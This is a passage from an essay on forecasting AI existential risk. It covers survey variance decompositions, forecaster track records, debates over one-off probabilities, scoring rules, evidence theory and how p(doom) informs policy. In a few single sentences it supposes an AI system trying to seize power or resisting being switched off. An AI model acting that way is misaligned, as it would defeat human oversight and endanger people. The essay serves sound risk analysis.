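The average growth rate in each scenario weights each forecast by the probability its forecaster gives that scenario. A gives rapid progress four times the probability that B does, so the average there is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% = 7.6%. If progress isn't rapid, A gets 40% of the weight and B gets 60%, for an average of 2.24%. The two averages are 5.36 percentage points apart.

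The total variance then splits into four parts.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.165 × 5.36² | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.0225 × 5.36² | 0.65 | 11% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.0384 | 0.19 | 3% |

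The 0.165 is the average of p × (1 − p) for the two forecasters, where p is the probability they give to rapid progress. For each forecaster, p × (1 − p) is largest when they think the two scenarios are equally likely, and zero when they are certain. The 0.0225 is the variance of the two probabilities, 40% and 10%, around their average. The 0.64 is the weighted variance of the two growth forecasts if progress is rapid (8% and 6%), and the 0.0384 is the weighted variance if it isn't (2% and 2.4%).

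Scenarios therefore account for 89% of the variance for A and B, who disagree mostly about the speed of progress, so Cunningham would be right about them.

### What the real forecasters disagreed about

The results for real people were almost the reverse. Each row of the next table divides up the variance of one group's forecasts.

| Forecast | Own uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
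|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth by 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, labour force participation in 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, labour force participation in 2050 | 71.8% | 25.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, labour force participation in 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Only about 5% of the variance in forecasts of growth by 2030 lies between scenarios, and nearly all of that comes from economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Their disagreement about growth within a given scenario is roughly 50 times as large as their disagreement about the scenarios. Learning the speed of progress wouldn't make growth much easier to predict either. The standard deviation of the combined growth forecast is 1.49 points overall, 1.36 if progress isn't rapid, and 1.98 if it is.

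The AI experts disagree much more about how many Americans will be in the labour force in 2050. Differences between people within a scenario make up 62% of the variance, almost twice the share that comes from each person's own uncertainty. Many of these experts seem fairly confident, but they expect different outcomes. About five sixths of their within-scenario disagreement is about the slow and moderate progress scenarios, partly because the experts give those scenarios most of the probability.

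Disagreement about the speed of AI progress adds little variance in these results because the economists expect speed to have little effect on growth. Rapid progress raises their combined growth forecast by only about one percentage point, compared with more than five for A and B, and the formula squares that difference. If the economists expected rapid progress to add ten points, their present disagreement about its probability would contribute about a hundred times as much variance.

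A comparison with LEAP supports the same conclusion without using variance. LEAP's economists, who answered a shorter version of the survey, gave a median probability of rapid progress twice as high as the main survey's economists did. Yet both groups' median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5%.

People can also agree on a forecast but disagree about policy. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', but 57.1% of the public wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 13.7% of economists.

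### Forecasts that didn't fit together

Many respondents gave overall forecasts that contradicted their scenario forecasts. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios can't consistently forecast 1.8% overall, because no weighted average of those numbers is below 2%. Karger and colleagues emailed experts and superforecasters to invite them to revise answers that looked inconsistent, then removed any forecasts that were still inconsistent. They didn't contact the public, and only 295 of 401 people's forecasts for growth by 2030 passed the check.

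The variance calculation required a stricter test of whether an economist's answers were consistent. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects growth of 5% in that case and 2.5% overall. Growth must then average 1.875% if progress isn't rapid. Uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid is enough to create a standard deviation of 1.25 points. But if the economist also gives an 80% chance that growth will be between 1.2% and 3.8%, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1 point. No belief about growth under slow or moderate progress could make these answers consistent, because the variance of growth in those cases would have to be negative.

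The researchers dropped such forecasts. The share was 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, according to the paper's main text, but 6% to 16% according to a table in its appendix. Among labour force forecasts for 2050, it was 24% for AI experts and 42% for the public. Some of these people may have had coherent beliefs that the researchers' fitted curves described badly. Others probably gave an overall range that described the most likely scenario and left too little room for less likely ones. Someone could likewise state a single p(doom) without averaging over scenarios, and nobody would notice unless that person also gave the scenario weights and conditional probabilities.

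Dropping these forecasts may also have biased the result. People who give rapid progress a substantial probability and expect it to have large effects are more likely to make forecasts that fail the test, and the scenarios matter most for these people. But the bias probably isn't large enough to reverse the finding. None of the superforecasters' forecasts of household income in 2050 failed the test, and disagreement within scenarios still made up 26% of the variance, compared with 0.2% for disagreement about which scenario will occur.

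### How the dividing lines affect the answer

How the researchers divided the scenarios matters more. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one pictures AI that barely counts as rapid progress and expects 3% growth, while the other pictures far more capable AI and expects 10%. Karger and colleagues would count this as disagreement within a scenario. If they had added a fourth scenario for extremely capable AI, some of it would have counted as disagreement about AI progress. Dividing scenarios more finely cannot reduce the share of variance between them, so 5% is better read as a minimum for how much AI's capabilities matter.

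The researchers acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because respondents' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. This is more reassuring for the 2030 forecasts than for the 2050 ones, because the scenarios stop in 2030. An AI expert who expects moderate progress until 2030 and explosive progress afterwards will give a very different forecast for 2050 from one who expects moderate progress throughout. The calculation treats this disagreement about AI progress as a disagreement about AI's effects, which could account for a good part of the AI experts' 62%.

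The survey was about growth, jobs and inequality, and we can't transfer its percentages to existential catastrophe. Economic growth can take many values, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. When people think an event has a probability of a few percent, nearly all the variance comes from each person's own uncertainty about whether it will happen, however much they disagree with one another. Researchers could still compare disagreement about which scenario will occur with disagreement about the risk within each scenario, but they would need scenario weights and conditional risks from the same people. LEAP has collected these in separate surveys, so its researchers could make the comparison for panelists who answered both.

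Until they do, the adversarial collaboration is the most direct evidence about doom. Like the economic survey, it showed that people who expect similar progress can disagree enormously about the consequences. But it involved only 22 people, and the institute chose them because they disagreed.

### Who has been right about AI?

Perhaps track records can settle the disagreement if argument doesn't. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

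| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. One reason may be that the experts expected more change everywhere, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

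In the institute's tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scoring people on AI questions that will be resolved within two years, and using the scores to decide how much weight to give their longer-term forecasts. This is sensible for forecasts of AI progress, but the tournament gives no reason yet to think it would identify the people who are right about extinction.

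AI has continued to outpace forecasts since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews the 18 months to October 2026, including his own predictions as a member of LEAP. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI less than two years after the survey. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

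These errors are less independent than they look, because rapid improvement in language models lies behind most of them. A person who missed it would have been wrong on nearly every question. Todd also blames the mistake of extending a straight line from early benchmark scores. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so people who do this will expect far too little improvement in later scores.

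LEAP's medians imply that people who underestimated AI progress should now raise their p(doom). An expert who raised the probability of rapid progress from 21% to 60%, for example, should raise the risk of catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to about 3.5%, a large relative increase that would still leave the expert far below the concerned group.

Forecasts of AI's effects have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large changes in growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. People who think even very capable AI will change the world slowly can cite this as support. But economists expect delays because businesses adopt new technology slowly, and an AI system trying to seize power wouldn't have to wait for them to adopt it.

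How much a sceptic should update depends on why their probability is low. Some sceptics in the 2023 project relied on the rule that the world changes slowly. The last few years count against that rule, at least for AI, and against a date like 2450 for AI displacing humans. Others thought that killing every human would be very difficult even for an advanced AI, and benchmark scores have little bearing on that.

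## Can a probability of an unprecedented catastrophe mean anything?

Some critics don't think AI catastrophe has a probability worth arguing about, though the sceptics and the worriers both do. Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Without past cases or a track record to base it on, a forecast of 10% might be no better than one of 1% or 40%.

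### Why have a credence at all?

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s gave the classic argument for probabilities that don't come from counting cases. They measured the strength of a belief by the bets a person would accept. As with the bloom tickets, someone whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*).

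Taken literally, the betting argument has little to do with doom, since nobody could collect on the bet. But Ramsey mentioned the "cunning bettor" only in passing, and Skyrms, in *Coherence*, treats the bettor as a dramatic device and the sure loss as a symptom of a deeper problem. Ramsey's complaint was that an incoherent person's choices depend on the wording of the options, as people's answers did in the experiments on categories. This could do harm even without a bookmaker. Officials who put doom at 18.5% on a list of two outcomes and 8.5% on a list of six might fund a safety programme after one meeting and cancel it after the next.

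Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that arguments linking beliefs to bets derive a rule about belief from facts about preferences, which may have nothing to do with what the evidence supports. Even if these arguments work, they don't determine which credence a person should hold. Someone who assigns 0.001% to doom and 99.999% to no doom is as coherent as someone who assigns the reverse.

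The other argument for giving a probability is that decisions imply one anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would remove all risk of a catastrophe that a government counts as a $1 trillion loss. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that refuses to pay is acting as if the chance is lower, even if it insists that nobody can know.

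This gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that the government compares expected costs and benefits. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani instead recommends proposing several options, criticising and improving them, and choosing the one that best survives criticism. A government using this method could reject the safeguard because engineers showed that it wouldn't work. But one obvious criticism of any expensive safeguard is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess that criticism without some idea of how likely the danger is.

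### Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, partly because words convey likelihood less precisely than numbers. It is "very unlikely" that people will reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would need new laws of physics. A 5% chance and a 25% chance of landing on Mars are both "unlikely", though a space agency might plan quite differently for each.

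Alexander also argues that giving a probability doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. The 50% describes how likely heads is relative to tails, and people can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

Alexander's best evidence is that some people are good at estimating probabilities. When Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. An oil trader who used the team's estimate of the chance of a presidential impeachment would do better over time than one who used a random number. If a number behaves in every way like the chance of an event, Alexander sees no reason to call it anything else.

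This is a convincing answer to people who think one-off events can't have probabilities. It doesn't show that anyone's probability of extinction has the same useful properties, because Samotsvety earned its record on questions whose answers are now known. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics. He says that someone who knew nothing should put the chance that AI can destroy the world at 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The 50% depends on listing only two outcomes, so it has the same flaw as any other equal split. But he is right that people do know something relevant, and the dispute is over how far that knowledge can narrow the estimate.

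### No reference class and no theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it hardly narrows the number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they largely agree with Alexander about the principle and don't mind if academics or companies make such forecasts, but they object to governments acting on them. They argue, for example, that a government that stops people from releasing AI models openly owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that somebody's hunch isn't enough.

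An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

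They admit that this is a matter of degree. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that Greece leaving the euro, which also had no precedent, still belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations and countries withdrawing from treaties. Even a loose class can rule out some numbers. A forecaster has reason not to start at 90%, because world-ending technologies are rare, or at one in a billion, because many large animals died out after humans arrived. That still leaves a huge range, and people who choose different classes will end up in different parts of it, as the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration did.

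A good theory can make it possible to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how their frequency falls with size, and can estimate from nuclear tests how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to predict when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, an assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid model. Even if that assumption were true, we couldn't infer from it whether people would keep control of AI.

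The reply is that no model removes the need for judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that a model can't calculate the probability that it is wrong, so even an asteroid forecast includes a guess at that probability. But the guess matters much less when the model has been checked against thousands of impacts. Carlsmith's six-step model is an example of how AI risk is modelled at present, and a person has to guess the probability of each step.

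Forecasts of extinction by AI varied widely in the 2022 tournament, even though the participants had spent months on the question. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. If these forecasts were measurements, we would consider the method unreliable.

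Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, who studies methods for estimating AI risk, objected in the comments on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it, and that policies should also have to make sense if the risk is high. Similarly, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *p(doom)* that our inability to estimate a danger doesn't protect us from it.

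Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is, and people who think the risk might be 10% will wonder why the burden doesn't fall on those who want to impose it on everyone else. Numbers are also hard to avoid. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of only 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that an optimist's number should be around 0.015%.

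### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Forecasters who can't explain their numbers can still earn trust by being right. Tetlock's method, as Harford summarises it, is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work for extinction, partly because of the wait but mainly because forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 and a forecast of 0% gets no penalty. Anyone who cared only about their score would therefore say 0%, whatever they believed.

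A forecaster's record on other questions might help, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second does the same but never gives an answer below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

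The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. If ε is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give, their average logarithmic scores differ by roughly ε². The random variation in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it falls below ε² only when N exceeds roughly 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million for ε = 0.01.

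Most of this luck comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. So a habit of exaggerating small risks can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor say. But the results would carry over to extinction by AI only if the thousand rare events resembled it closely enough, and it has no reference class from which to draw them.

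They also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who puts 0% on an event that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. This isn't quite right because, as they write in a note to their own essay, a forecaster gets the best logarithmic score on average by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. The mean can be well above the typical value when a few possibilities are very dangerous, but this follows from the law of total probability and doesn't distort the estimate.

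One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, since those can be checked. The 2022 tournament used it for its long-run questions. If all forecasters work hard on the question and have no better clue to each other's answers, their best prediction of those answers should be their own best estimate of the truth. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

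Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. There is so little evidence that extra work may not bring forecasters closer to the truth, and the tournament's published medians now give them an excellent clue to what others will say. Someone who believes the risk is 5% but expects everyone else to stay near the published 0.38% will score better by writing 0.38%. The forecasters could then agree more closely each time without learning anything about the risk.

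According to the organisers' summary, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This gives sceptics some support, but superforecasters, who mostly gave low numbers, made up a large part of the tournament, and it is easier to guess the majority view if you share it.

Another substitute is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford sees this as an advantage of AIRO, whose questions begin with losses small enough to observe. Like counts of small asteroids, these might help us estimate the risk of larger ones. The blogger titotal doubts that this can work for AI, arguing in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people fear. We will learn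 from AIRO's smaller questions whether its models can forecast accidents, cybercrime and epidemics well, but we would still need a reason to think that an AI takeover is a larger version of the same thing.

### Leaving part of the probability uncommitted

If the evidence is this thin, a single number may hide how little anyone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes separately measuring the evidence for doom, the evidence against it, and the ignorance.

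Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four faces can have stars, so a star is plausible to a degree of 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. Both terms come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. If you assume that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is the share of faces you haven't seen. When you have seen the whole die, all three numbers are the same.

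In ordinary probability, whatever you don't assign to an event must go to its negation, but evidence theory doesn't require this. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a colonel of murder, you have a Belief of 80% in the colonel's guilt. The other 20% is the chance that the testimony is worthless, which isn't evidence of innocence.

The same method works for doom, bloom and stagnation. Suppose a forecaster uses the evidence to assign a weight of 0.05 to doom, 0.15 to bloom and 0.20 to stagnation, and leaves 0.60 uncommitted. The lower bound for doom is the weight that supports it, 0.05. The upper bound also includes the uncommitted weight, all of which might belong to doom, so it is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65.

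| Outcome | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Bloom | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Stagnation | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.40 and the upper bounds to 2.20. Neither sum has to be 1, because the lower bounds leave out the uncommitted weight and the upper bounds include it three times, once for each outcome.

To get a single probability of doom from this, the forecaster has to decide how to divide the 0.60. Sharing it equally among the three outcomes gives doom 0.05 + 0.20 = 25%. If the list has only doom and "no doom", an equal share gives 0.05 + 0.30 = 35%, and if it has doom and five other outcomes, 0.05 + 0.10 = 15%. The range of 0.05 to 0.65 is the same for all three lists. Evidence theory can therefore avoid partition dependence if forecasters resist dividing the 0.60 equally. The studies of untrained people who gave ranges suggest that this is hard.

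New evidence can also count against one outcome without favouring either of the others. Suppose the forecaster learns something of this kind about bloom and moves 0.20 of the uncommitted weight to "doom or stagnation". The upper bound for bloom falls from 0.75 to 0.55. The bounds for doom don't change, because the moved weight could already have belonged to doom.

Lohn writes each expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn then calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] has complete evidence and one at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, but both get a probability of 25%. A sceptic at 0.1% and a worrier at 25% could both put the strength of the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005 and disagree only about the strength of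 the evidence against it. Asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side would reveal this.

However, the formula is only one of several ways to get a single probability. It gives 25% because it leaves out the expert's ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into almost 50%. An expert who really is 99.6% ignorant has no good reason to prefer 25%, so the number given to a politician who asks for one depends on the choice of conversion rule.

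The result of combining experts' estimates also depends heavily on what their numbers mean. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%, based on independent evidence. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, neither has evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If the rest is assigned to no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and conflict on the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives catastrophe a combined 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

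So the same 15% and 20% can become 4% or 32%. Real AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent. Lohn suggests a form of averaging for them, which would keep the result between 15% and 20%. He acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, that no rule is always best, and that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He also warns that once analysts have combined conflicting evidence, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be lower and upper bounds on a probability. They are still bounds in the example with doom, bloom and stagnation because it has only one body of evidence.

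### Can anyone act on a range?

Philosophers have debated a similar proposal, called imprecise probability, for decades. It represents a person's state of belief as a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Isaac Levi argued that on some evidence any exact number would be unwarranted and arbitrary. Scott Sturgeon held that when the evidence is fuzzy, a person's attitude should be fuzzy too. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes both and disagrees, because he thinks people who hold a range of probabilities can't explain how they should act.

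Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of doom is above 10%. A forecaster whose range is 5% to 65% can't tell from that range whether to buy it, because it is worth buying at 65% but not at 5%. The forecaster could always act on the worst case, but then the 5% has no effect on the decision. Acting on the midpoint, 35%, means relying on a single probability again.

Elga's example involves two bets, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. With an exact probability p, the first bet is favourable if p is below 60% and the second if p is above 40%, so a person with an exact probability will always want at least one. Someone whose probability is a range from 5% to 65% might turn down both, because each is unfavourable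 for some probabilities in that range, and so give up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no rational person would do that, and that none of the rules proposed for ranges forbids it without causing other problems.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. The philosopher Jake Chandler finds that at least one version of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* responds to the challenge with a rule for choosing.

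In AI policy, an undetermined choice isn't obviously a defect. If the evidence doesn't settle whether a safeguard is worth its cost, a government that adopts an exact 12% settles the question only by pretending to know more than it does. Without that number, it still has to act, but it will choose on other grounds, such as how much caution it owes the public, and it is better if people can see that it is doing so. Elga's argument also doesn't imply that one number is correct for everybody. According to a summary of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, he requires each person's credence to be exact but lets different people draw different credences from the same evidence.

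Ranges also settle more decisions than they seem to. Suppose a treaty would halve the risk, whatever the risk is. Every probability in the range then falls by half, so the treaty helps even though the range with it (2.5% to 32.5%) overlaps the range without it (5% to 65%). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* stresses that the lower and upper values leave out part of what a person believes. Here they leave out the belief that the treaty would halve the risk whatever its size, which is what matters for the decision.

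### When one number is enough

A decision often needs less precision than the debate about p(doom) suggests. Marcus quotes Englander's advice to start by working out at what probabilities the decision would change. If a government would do the same thing for any p(doom) between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate is in that range, it has no reason to spend money on a better estimate.

The simplest case is an action that has the same cost and removes the same fraction of the risk in every scenario. It is worth taking if

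fraction removed × p(doom) × loss > cost.

An action that removes a tenth of the risk and costs a thousandth of what we would lose in a catastrophe is worthwhile if p(doom) is above 1%. Forecasters at 2% and 50% can both support it, whatever scenarios lie behind their estimates. A commenter under *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* goes further and says that a decision-maker who wants to halve a risk doesn't need to know its level. That is true when choosing between measures that cost the same, since the one that removes the larger fraction of the risk is better at any level. But the level matters when deciding whether to act at all, because halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, while halving a 0.02% risk removes only a hundredth of a point.

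If the effect or the cost differs between scenarios, the test becomes

sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(doom | scenario) × fraction removed × loss > sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × cost,

and p(doom) no longer appears in it. For example, a system of government inspections might halve the risk if progress is slow enough for the inspectors to keep up, and do nothing if progress is rapid. It would be worthless to forecaster A, whose risk all comes from rapid progress, and would remove four percentage points for forecaster B, although both have a p(doom) of 10%. Costs vary too. A pause in AI development would cost far more in a future where AI was about to cure cancer than in one where it was about to stall, so anyone weighing a pause needs to know how likely each of those futures is.

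A probability of catastrophe is also a poor guide to a decision when it already assumes what we will decide. Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter on AI Snake Oil, asks us to imagine that astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone is sure we will deflect it. The probability of extinction is then about zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection because the risk is so low. For asteroids, we can avoid this confusion by forecasting what would happen if nobody did anything. Sharpe thinks AI has no such baseline, because AI exists only if people build it, and they take some precautions just to make a product that works, as Christiano also noted. Sharpe concludes that probabilities of extinction from AI are useless.

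Publishing a forecast can even make it wrong. Suppose the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and that they act only if experts put the risk above 10%. If the experts say 2%, governments do nothing and the risk is 20%. If they say 20%, governments act and the risk is 2%. Any single probability the experts publish will be wrong. But "20% if you do nothing, 2% if you do this" is correct whatever the governments decide, so Sharpe's conclusion is too strong. His argument counts against forecasts that don't say what people will do, but not against those that compare two specific policies.

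Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same point in a talk that Marcus quotes. She had put the overall probability of doom at 19% that morning, but advised her audience not to take this figure very seriously. She added that several of the numbers behind it could change if people acted differently, for example by working harder to find out what goes on inside AI systems.

### A right number and the wrong plan

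In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, Yudkowsky's first complaint about p(doom) is also that people should ask for the chance of doom given some action. His second is that people with the same number can have wildly different models of what will happen. He adds that most people lack the calibration training needed to state such a number meaningfully, and that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may damage one's thinking. He compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) for a similar reason, saying that the habit of asking makes off-the-cuff numbers seem more important than they are.

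The first two complaints are right, but they are reasons to give more numbers. According to one reply in the discussion, someone working to prevent an AI takeover should have an estimate of its probability given particular facts about AI and particular precautions, and would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate. Yudkowsky's complaint about intuitions may apply to him but not to others. One commenter pointed out that people who put numbers on several beliefs can check whether those numbers are consistent.

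His replacement question, about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, leaves unclear whose policy it means and how low the risk must be before extinction counts as prevented. One commenter compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. No such policy existed. Some policies made an invasion less likely, but saying so is a claim about probability.

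Harford's objection would apply even if p(doom) were perfectly accurate. His mainframe planners may have been right about the demand for computing and still unprepared for the laptop, and he thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. Suppose a government learned that p(doom) was exactly 10%. It would know that the danger deserved a large budget, but not whether to spend it on vaccines, on treaties about automated weapons, or on ways to switch off an AI system that resists. If most of the 10% came from the risk that power would gradually pass to machines without anyone deciding to stop it, a government that had prepared for a sudden attack would have very little protection, despite knowing the correct probability.

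## How should these probabilities be asked for and reported?

A questionnaire can distort a forecast, and so can the headline that reports it. Researchers have remedies for both problems, but all of them have drawbacks.

### Asking with more than one list

The most direct remedy is to randomly assign respondents to different lists of outcomes. Half of a panel might divide 100% between doom and one other outcome, while the other half divides it among doom and five others. If the two groups give doom similar probabilities, the list had little effect. Otherwise, the researchers can publish both figures so that readers can see how much the list affected the answers.

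Detecting how the number of categories affects forecasts takes many respondents. With 50 AI researchers in each group, chance alone would typically make the two groups' averages differ by about 4.6 percentage points, more than the 3.3 points that a change from five categories to three might produce. A panel of a few dozen specialists could detect only a very large effect.

Giving everyone both lists would require fewer people, but respondents remember what they wrote. Prava and colleagues found that earlier answers bias later ones, and that the amount of bias depends on the order of the questions and whether they share a page. Careful design didn't remove the problem. A forecaster who puts doom at 10% on the first list may repeat the 10% on the second to look consistent, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the list had no effect.

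Respondents can also propose categories themselves, which helps catch outcomes the survey missed. Their reasons for hesitating to answer can suggest categories too. According to *A Perspective on Confidence and its use in Focusing Attention* (2016), people are uncomfortable giving an exact probability when the event depends on other uncertain events. Its suggested remedy starts with asking them what those other events are. For example, someone who won't give a p(doom) because "it depends on whether governments act" has already identified two scenarios, one in which governments act and one in which they don't.

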